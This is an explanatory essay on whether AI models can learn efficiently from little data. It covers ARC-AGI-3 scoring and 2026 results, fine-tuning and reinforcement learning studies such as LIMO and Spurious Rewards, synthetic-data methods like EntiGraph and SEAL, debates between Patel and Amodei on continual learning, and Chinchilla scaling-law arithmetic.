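ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

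The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, let h be the number of actions taken by a mid-ranked person among those who finished it, and a the number taken by the AI system. The system's score for the level is (h/a)², with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the score is 25%. A failed level scores zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

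Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that matched people on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all the games.

This makes ARC-AGI-3 an unusually direct measure of data efficiency, since the data is whatever a player sees by acting in the game. A score is not the share of games a system solved. A system that played the first level of every five-level game as efficiently as a person, and finished no other levels, would score only 6.7%.

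ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not show that a typical person can finish them all. The value of h leaves out anyone who failed the level, which makes the human standard harder to beat.

### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The early scores in the table come from the foundation's paper and the newsletter writer Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives both Astra scores.

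| Model | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses old material when the conversation gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 percentage points higher than its best result with the Standard harness.

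OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes turning on the same two features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the new score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because every customer can use them and OpenAI did not develop them for this test.

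Astra's 62.7% is therefore the right figure to compare with the other models in the table. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can learn when it keeps what it has worked out. Both scores come from the same weights and games, so the lower score with the Standard harness is probably due more to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this by writing itself a compact notation for each game, with the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. A model that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as a person did, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration even once they could finish the games.

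By this measure, Astra learns from less experience than people do. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for each one they finished. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step change but does not claim that it has reached human-level general intelligence.

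### Did developers train for the test?

Claude Opus 5 was among the first leading models finished after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games and rewarded exploration, planning and recovery from mistakes. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3.

The best evidence for targeted training comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although the Witness results can't show what Anthropic did.

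To limit the value of such training, the foundation published only 25 games, which are easier than the private ones and deliberately unlike them. The foundation's own experiments show why this was necessary. With a harness researchers built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Targeted training probably explains part of the rise, especially for Opus 5. It can't explain the difference between Astra's two scores, and it seems unlikely to fully explain beating people on 96% of levels in private games. Practice on similar games also gives a model a prior, but people have one too, as the experiments with altered video games showed. It is harder to tell how far the skill extends. A model with thousands of hours of practice at working out small games may be very good at that and much worse at learning how a hospital schedules its operating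 theatres.

### Training on a few hundred examples, or one

Two results from 2025 seemed to show that a model can also learn a great deal from very little through changes to its weights.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American competition, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. When the same model was fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary examples instead, it scored only 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH-500.

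Ye and colleagues selected the 817 examples from a pool of tens of millions of problems. They kept problems that were hard for existing models and chose long, clear solutions, some of them written by stronger models. A person who learns from 817 problems doesn't usually have them selected from such a large pool.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave nearly identical results.

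The model trained on only one example, but it attempted that problem about a thousand times in each of hundreds of training steps. It soon got the problem right almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept improving long afterwards. One of the problems that worked well as the single training example was to find the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. The model could already do almost all of it, and the recorded answer was slightly wrong (12.8 miles an hour instead of 12.7).

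The training probably got the model to use mathematics it already knew, since a problem about a sail seems unlikely to teach algebra, geometry and probability. Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected form. Training that rewarded only the form of the answer raised the MATH-500 score to about 65%, and the remaining 8.6 points of the gain came from the problem itself.

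### Learning or elicitation?

One way to tell learning from elicitation is to make the training data useless and see whether the model still improves. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model of the same family, with reinforcement learning and changing what earned the reward.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
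|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues traced much of this to the Qwen models' tendency to reason by writing computer code, even when they cannot run it. Qwen's responses with code were more often correct, and training raised their share from about 65% of responses to over 90%. Random rewards could raise this share because the training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, and that limit favours what the model already tends to do. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models,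 which lacked the same useful tendency.

Some of the gain may have come from memorisation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests it had seen the problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model's performance but random rewards did not.

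LIMO's own results also point to elicitation. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same examples. Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME, while Qwen1.5 scored 9.2%. The models differed mainly in what they had learned in pretraining. Ye and colleagues similarly concluded that a few good examples are enough when a model already has the knowledge and only needs to be shown how to use it.

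In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. Training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, rather than teaching them to find new ones.

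Elicitation is still valuable to a company if it can double a model's score with 817 examples. But it can't teach a model the syntax of Cangjie or the Kalamang word for "dog". To generalise data-efficiently in a new subject, a model has to learn from the information in the dataset, and the mathematics experiments are poor evidence that this happens.

### What fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning can put new facts into a model's weights, but the model often can't use them flexibly. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the best-known example of this failure. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The model often answered correctly when asked about facts in the order it had seen them. When the order was reversed, it was almost always wrong, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than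 a random one.

The same thing happened with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

A person might forget the first fact and get both questions wrong, but would rarely remember it in only one direction. The reversal curse also applies only to facts a model learned in training. If the prompt includes "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", even a weak model can identify the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*.

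Lampinen and colleagues found the same contrast with their invented celebrities and extended the comparison to simple deductions. If a dataset states that all glons are yomps and that all yomps are rough, the model should be able to infer that all glons are rough. The model was also generally better at such deductions when the dataset was in its prompt.

The researchers then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They put the training data in the model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The model did much better than when it was fine-tuned on the original data alone, and in some tests it did better than the model with the original data in its prompt. So the weights could hold the missing inferences, but ordinary fine-tuning had not produced them.

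### Writing more text from the same source

Several methods apply this idea to real documents, including EntiGraph, which Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) developed in *Synthetic continued pretraining*.

1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places, objects and ideas.
2. For a pair of entities, or sometimes three, the model writes a passage about how they relate in the document.
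3. It repeats this for many combinations. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs, so even a short text can produce a lot of varied material.
4. The researchers train another model on all these passages, along with a little ordinary text to stop it forgetting other things.

Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and stories containing 1.3 million tokens, and used EntiGraph to generate 455 million tokens from them. They then gave Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions about the documents, which it could not see during the test. It scored 39.5% before any further training and 38.2% after training on the original text, so ordinary training did not improve its score. Training on simple paraphrases brought it to about 43%, and training on the EntiGraph text brought it to 56.2%.

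When the untrained model could search the documents while answering, it scored 60.4%. EntiGraph therefore gave the model about 80% of the benefit of being able to search the documents, using about 350 synthetic tokens for every original one. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each further improvement needed much more text than the last.

GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than the one being trained, generated the passages, so the smaller model may have been learning information from GPT-4's own training. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions without the documents.

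*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model learns from its own notes instead of a stronger model's. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on it. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, quiz the copies without the passage, and train the model to write more notes like those that led to good answers. After two rounds of this training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 47.0% of questions about a new passage when fine-tuned on its own notes, up from 32.7% before it had seen the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5%, and using notes from GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%.

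SEAL needs little text per passage, but it is slow to train, because testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and quizzing. It also doesn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers updated the same model with one passage after another, the model gradually got worse at the earlier ones.

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) applies the same principle to rules that a model has to use, not just recall. One of its tasks is to calculate the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules, only some of which apply to any given customer. From the rules and three example questions, a model generates thousands of new questions and identifies which rules each one needs. It answers each question with only those rules in the prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same answers without any rules in the prompt.

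Training on only the three example questions gave 3% accuracy. Training on 8,000 invented questions gave 36%, which was higher than the model's accuracy with the rules in its prompt. When the model wrote the training answers with all 30 rules in its prompt, instead of only the relevant ones, accuracy was 30%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve, apparently because it could hardly apply the rules even when they were in its prompt.

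Translating Kalamang was harder, and SIEVE raised the chrF score for translation into English from 15.9 to 24.5, using 16,000 synthetic examples based on 50,000 tokens of the grammar book and translations. Asawa and colleagues say in one place that this matches the model with the book in its prompt, and in another that it falls short. Larger models score far higher when given the book.

In all these methods, a model has to understand the material in its prompt before that material can be trained into the weights. If the model can't learn the material by reading it, it will write poor training text. Progress in fine-tuning on small datasets may therefore depend heavily on progress in in-context learning.

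### Learning a tool from its manual

Suppose a company has written its own warehouse software, with a 200-page manual that no model has seen in training. At 500 words a page, it has 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens. The manual explains on page 12 that the "hold" command locks a batch, and on page 140 that "export" skips any locked batch. An employee who has just put a batch on hold asks why it is missing from the export.

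The simplest solution is to put the manual in the prompt. The model can then connect the two pages, quote them and answer questions in either direction, such as which command locks a batch. If the software changes, someone can replace the relevant page. If the model has access to the software, it can also try out commands, which made a large difference with Cangjie.

Reading takes a lot of memory, though, because a language model stores the results of its calculations for every token in the prompt to avoid repeating them for each word it writes. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of this manual. On a single chip, a smaller Llama model's total output per second fell by a factor of 77 when the prompt grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. When the session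 ended, the company would also lose anything the model had discovered by experiment, unless the model had saved notes.

The company could instead fine-tune the model on the manual. If it trained on the raw pages, the model might learn to recite them without being able to explain the missing batch. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on raw documents, their system memorised the text perfectly but got worse at answering other kinds of questions about it.

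A better approach is to have a model write about the manual first. If asked how "hold" and "export" are related, it would produce the explanation the employee needs. At EntiGraph's rate of 350 synthetic tokens for each original one, the whole manual would require about 46 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining but a lot of text for learning one manual.

The fine-tuned model would then answer without the manual in its prompt, and its knowledge would last from one session to the next. But it would probably miss connections that nobody had thought to write about, and it couldn't check the exact wording of a page. It might also lose some of its other skills. When a new version of the software changed what "hold" does, the company would have to train the old rule out of the model and the new one in.

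Eyuboglu and colleagues tried a method between the two. They left the weights unchanged and trained a compact replacement for the stored calculations, using conversations that the model had with itself about the document. On average, this worked as well as putting the document in the prompt and used about a thirty-ninth of the memory. The warehouse company could use this method to consult the manual with less memory, and could discard the replacement when the software changed, but it would have to generate the conversations again for each new version.

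## Would data-efficient generalisation be a new stage of capability?

Data-efficient generalisation would probably be a new stage of capability for work that comes with little data, but probably not for common office tasks, which developers can already cover by collecting examples. The answer also depends on what "stage" means. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the word for a step in producing a model when he called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the "new major stage" that developers added to training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

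A new stage of capability should mean more than an extra step in training. Three tests help to identify one: whether models can do work that no realistic amount of extra data would have let them do, whether developers build and deploy systems differently, and whether later progress becomes faster. An ability can pass all three tests even if it develops gradually.

### Two earlier candidates

Few-shot prompting clearly changed how developers applied language models to tasks. Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a model to sort customer complaints usually collected labelled examples and fine-tuned a model for that job. Afterwards, users could adapt one shared model by writing a prompt, although the examples in it often only elicited what the model could already do. Few-shot prompting had less effect on which tasks models were used for. Developers could already have collected data for most of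 them, so the main gain was in tasks too small to justify collecting a dataset. Any effect on the pace of AI progress was probably indirect, because companies could now sell access to one general model and so had a reason to make it larger.

In-context learning improved gradually. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that he noticed it around the time of GPT-2. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, the model could roughly continue the pattern, though it had never seen that exact task. GPT-3 was much better at learning from its prompt, but Patel (2025) points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that it did not "solve" in-context learning, which still has plenty of room to improve.

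Reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering, also changed how AI companies train models. The companies now buy or build large numbers of training environments, which are tasks with a program that checks the result. The evidence is mixed on whether this training made new tasks possible. It produces worked attempts that nobody had already written down, so more web text would not have been an obvious substitute. But the mathematics experiments suggest that much of its effect is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities the model already had.

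The effect of reasoning models on the pace of progress is disputed. Amodei says that results on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, much as they did in pretraining. Patel objected in December 2025 that nobody had published a reliable trend for reinforcement learning. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Leading models have improved greatly since then, but companies do not publish enough to show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

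Reasoning models built on chain-of-thought prompting, the known technique of having a model write out its steps. According to *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, developers pushed this technique 10 or 100 times harder. A change in methods can therefore be large even when the science behind it is familiar.

### The case for a new stage

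The strongest argument for a new stage comes from rare tasks. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work recently involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects that the training would not be worth the trouble, because the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the next small task would need another training set.

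Special training for a task pays only if n × v is greater than F, where F is the cost of the training, n is the number of times anyone will use the skill, and v is the value of each use after running costs. Suppose the experts, marking schemes and environments for one skill cost $1 million. That comes to a tenth of a cent per use if the skill is used a billion times, but $2,000 per slide if a single laboratory has 500 slides to check.

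A data-efficient model would lower F, perhaps to an hour of the biologist's time, and tasks with a small n would become worth automating. Patel thinks these tasks make up a large part of most jobs. He says workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and that these differ from person to person and day to day. In his view, a developer can't automate even one job by training a model in a fixed set of skills beforehand.

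With enough money, someone could still collect data on macrophages, but in other fields money would not help much. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that reinforcement learning needs tasks a model can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. Coding suits this well, because a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same program to repair. Training models to operate ordinary websites is harder, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of work. Patel thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

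Better coding models may soon build those copies themselves, but nobody can build a copy of an election campaign or a new company. The result may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. To become good at such work from experience, models have to learn from a few attempts. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a broader version of this argument in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They say that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. They have founded a company to build such agents, so they have an interest in the answer.

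Robotics has a similar shortage of data. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's essay on the data gap, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work. If people can make existing robots useful this quickly, the hardware cannot be the only obstacle.

The change in methods could also be large. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. Patel argues that continual learning depends on data efficiency, because one user or company produces little data. His example is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and keeps learning after release. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which teach it the same thing,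 whether users accept its suggestions. Patel knows of no released model that learns different things for different users in this way.

Developers would also have to test models differently. They can now evaluate a model, release it and assume that its weights will stay the same. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, warns that many methods of evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) rely on this assumption and do not suit a model that keeps changing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same problem. It also argues that the shift to continual learning could come quickly, because models already hold vast knowledge in their weights and can learn a lot from the prompt, and lack only a way to store what they learn from the prompt in their weights.

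The argument that data-efficient generalisation would speed up AI progress depends on what models could learn from use. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and says that this currently does almost nothing to improve them. In the future he describes, a model works alongside someone for a week, and if the person approves of the result, the developer trains the lessons into the shared model. The model then gets better at tasks close to those it already knew, which prepares it for slightly less familiar ones. But many businesses would not let a developer train on their internal work. Lessons that stayed inside one company would help that company but do little to speed up AI progress.

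### Markers people have proposed

Some people have suggested achievements that would show data-efficient generalisation had arrived. One commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another LessWrong post, proposed learning to play chess as well as the best people from about as much data as they use. A person who played or studied ten games a day for fifteen years would see about 55,000 games. AlphaZero played 40 million practice games, over 700 times as many.

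The post's author had argued that Claude could already play a newly invented game to some extent after reading the rules and a few examples, and that notes on its mistakes could help a fresh copy play better. The commenter, writing in early 2026, replied that language models could learn the rules of chess from a prompt but could not learn to play at the top level that way, and did not seem on course to. Network capacity is not the obstacle, since researchers have trained a transformer with only 270 million parameters to play at grandmaster level on a chess engine's judgements of positions.

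Chess is a flawed marker, however. If practice games count as compute rather than data, AlphaZero has already passed, because it used no human games. The marker is informative only if the learner is a general model that nobody designed for chess. Language models' training data also includes a lot of writing about chess, so a new game of similar depth would be a fairer test. Even then, a model with access to a computer might write a program to play the game, much as GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs to produce Brainfuck.

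The table lists this marker alongside others from the same commenter, the robot example from the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Patel's question to Amodei about his video editors.

| Proposed marker | Why it would be hard to judge |
|---|---|
| Top-level chess from about as many games as a person sees | Models have read about chess, and practice games may or may not count as data |
| Solving problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning how from the prompt | Models may have trained on similar problems |
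| Fluency in a theory or set of facts that the current project is still developing | Reciting a theory is easier to check than using it well |
| Practical skill that written notes can't convey | It is hard to prove that no set of notes would have been enough |
| Operating an unfamiliar robot within hours | People have used their hands for years before they begin |
| Picking up on the job what a video editor knows after six months | Success depends on one employer's taste |

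A system could also pass a marker without starting a new stage. The LessWrong post *EfficientZero* describes a game-playing system of that name that reached 116% of the median human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, compared with about 41% for the best earlier system. EfficientZero did this by playing dozens of imagined steps for every real one. That was an impressive gain in data efficiency, but Patel calls a similar approach for language models speculative, because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

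### The case against

Language models can learn extremely inefficiently and still make economic sense. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would never repay the cost of the training, but, as Dwarkesh Podcast's essay points out, a model can do that reading once and then serve billions of sessions. The essay also takes AI companies' revenue as evidence that covering common tasks with training data is very valuable, even if models learn far less efficiently than people.

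Amodei goes further, telling Patel that the difference in data efficiency is a real puzzle but "probably doesn't matter". He says Anthropic wants to train the model on a broad enough range of tasks for it to generalise to others, as GPT-2 did after training on a wide sample of the web, rather than build environments to teach every skill separately. If that works, nobody has to pay F for the macrophage task alone, because the cost of broad training is spread over many tasks as well as many uses of each one.

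Developers can also divide the cost between customers with similar needs. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a company that fine-tunes a model for legal work, then makes versions for different countries, large law firms and individual departments. Each version has fewer users than the last but needs less extra training. The commenter thinks companies do little of this today because general models improve so fast that the fine-tuned versions would soon be out of date. AI could transform the economy without filling every niche role, and a model fine-tuned to edit podcasts in general might be good enough for most podcasters.

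The post proposes that models store knowledge specific to one workplace in notes instead of in their weights. In its example, a model can hold a million tokens in its prompt and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half has room for 50 days of notes. By then, the developer may have released a better model that can take over the notes and condense them. The figures are invented, but the author considers them pessimistic because many notes could point to longer documents stored elsewhere.

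Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares this to having each student try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next student, who has never played. The comparison is convincing for skills that take practice, but less so for facts such as which customers need a German invoice. A model can also read and keep in context far more text than a person, so notes may help it more than they would help a student.

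Another objection is that models may learn a little more efficiently each year, with no single release that clearly marks a new stage. Patel himself expects continual learning to develop this way. He thinks one company will release a partial version, others will copy and improve it, and many years may pass before it reaches human level. Amodei likewise describes AI progress as a set of smooth but steep exponentials.

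High compute requirements could also limit the effect, as some participants in forum debates have argued. Suppose a new method needs a thousandth of the data but a thousand times the compute. A company with that much compute might get an equally capable model by using it on existing methods, at least while it could still find more data. The first successful methods might also be modest, such as training repeatedly on the same text, which has diminishing returns.

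In-context learning already shows this trade-off in its use of memory. By Patel's calculation, the Llama 3 70B model stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits its weights can hold per token of training data. Learning this way over years of work could therefore take a lot of memory, though the ratio doesn't mean that a prompt teaches the model 35 million times as much.

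Heavy compute use matters less where no one can get more data. If a new company has only one history to learn from, using a thousand times more compute on that history may be worthwhile because there is no way to learn the same thing with less. A method that needs so much compute might therefore have almost no effect on everyday text tasks and still make models useful in some fields with little data.

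### Three kinds of work

Millions of businesses have clerical staff match supplier invoices to purchase orders. Accountants can check the answers, and developers can build copies of the software for a model to practise on. Each use is worth little, but there are an enormous number of them. A data-efficient model would adapt faster to one firm's unusual suppliers and might cost less to set up. The task is already possible without such a model, though, so the case against a new stage is stronger here.

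Video editing for a particular podcast better supports the case for a new stage, because it is full of one-off decisions. Editors spend months learning what the host and the audience like. Amodei told Patel that a sufficiently capable model could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, ask the staff questions, and then do the job. Patel objected that language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job when he asks them to pick the best clips from a transcript, and that he can't help them improve over time as he could an employee.

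Amodei's proposal depends on how much of the editor's knowledge a model can recover from old edits and comments. He points out that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code. Patel answers that code is an unusually complete record of past work, and that most jobs have no such record. An old edit shows what the editor cut but often not why. Watching the host react to ten new edits might be more useful than reading a thousand old ones, and a larger archive could not easily replace the ability to learn from those ten. But a model might do that learning entirely in its prompt, through steady improvement in an ability that models already have.

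Research that invents new concepts gives the strongest reason to expect a new stage. A new theory has no textbooks, no experts to hire and no worked problems to practise on. Data efficiency may matter little at the moment of invention, but a scientist who thinks of a new concept must soon become fluent enough with it to build another on top of it, with only a few pages of notes and some early results to learn from.

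In one sceptical argument from the forum debates, language models work in a sealed data centre for the equivalent of a century, with long prompts and notes but no changes to their weights. On this view, they could not create whole new fields of science, because prompts and notes can't replace learning in the weights. The usual reply is that much research applies general skills, which models may already have, to new problems. In mathematics, a model can also practise on proofs that a program can check. Such practice could produce new results within an existing theory without showing that a model can become expert in a theory it has just invented. Not all research is like this, however. Forethought's analysis of whether AI could speed up its own development also does not rest on models first learning as efficiently as people.

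### Facts and words

Patel thinks human-like learning would be hugely important and will arrive gradually. Amodei expects existing methods to deliver most of the benefit, and also thinks developers may well solve continual learning. Neither is predicting a new stage if a stage has to begin suddenly. But few-shot prompting suggests that a gradual improvement can be enough if a stage only has to change what AI can do. According to Interconnects, large gains in continual learning would require an unexpected scientific breakthrough. Even then, users might feel the effects gradually.

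Under the three tests, data-efficient generalisation would almost certainly change methods if it let models learn lasting skills from one workplace. It would also make new tasks possible in fields where no one can collect enough data or repeat the same situation. It is less certain to change the pace, because that depends on whether developers could combine what models learned in different places.

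The remaining disagreements are about facts. One is how much valuable work consists of tasks too rare to justify training a model specifically for them. Dwarkesh Podcast's essay counts even software engineering among the jobs with many unfamiliar problems, and Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Winning that bet would be weak evidence for his view, because cheaper programming could also raise demand for the people who direct it.

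Another question is how far training on repeatable tasks carries over to work that can't be repeated. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He has also said that models may get worse on prompts longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that the generalisation has limits, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The less training carries over, the more a model has to learn from the scarce data of each new job. The value of learning that way depends on how much compute it takes to learn more from the same data.

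## How far can larger models and better training stretch a fixed dataset?

Researchers can now train on 100 or 200 million tokens and match the results a standard method would get from about five to thirteen times as much text, mainly by using far more compute on each token. Under the usual formula for predicting loss, making a model infinitely large with no other change would save a similar amount of data. These gains are small compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and people, and nobody has shown that they hold on the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

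### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's held-out loss from its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict text. For example, many different words could follow "She opened the". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data.

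Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to many training runs and published the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The exponents a and b determine how quickly each term shrinks, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces the data term by about 18%.

### How much data would a larger model save?

Because the formula adds the two terms, a larger model can make up for having less data. Write P for the parameter term, A/N^a, and Q for the data term, B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can be as large as P + Q before its loss is as high as the original model's. If it reaches that loss with D′ tokens, then

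B/D′^b = P + Q

Dividing both sides by Q, which is B/D^b, gives (D/D′)^b = 1 + P/Q. The data-efficiency multiplier is therefore

D/D′ = (1 + P/Q)^(1/b)

How far a larger model can stretch the data depends on how the developer split the original compute budget between model size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so training a 1% larger model on 1% less data takes about the same compute. That change lowers P by a% and raises Q by b%. At the best split the two effects cancel, so aP = bQ and P/Q = 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82. The multiplier for a compute-optimal model is then 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, whatever the model's size.

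This agrees with the "factor of ~10" in Dwarkesh Podcast's essay on the data gap. Patel uses it to answer the argument that people learn from less data because their brains are larger. On that argument, the brain's 100 trillion synapses correspond to parameters, of which leading models have about 5 trillion. By the formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4.5, and making it infinitely large would less than double that reduction.

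A small model trained on a lot of text has more to gain from added size. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, P is about 0.175 and Q about 0.084, which gives a multiplier of about 55. An infinitely large model could therefore match the small model's loss with 270 billion tokens. Developers train small models on this much text because they are cheap to run, and the resulting models are limited mainly by their size. The multiplier of 55 is consistent with Patel, since a small model's loss is easier to match than a leading model's.

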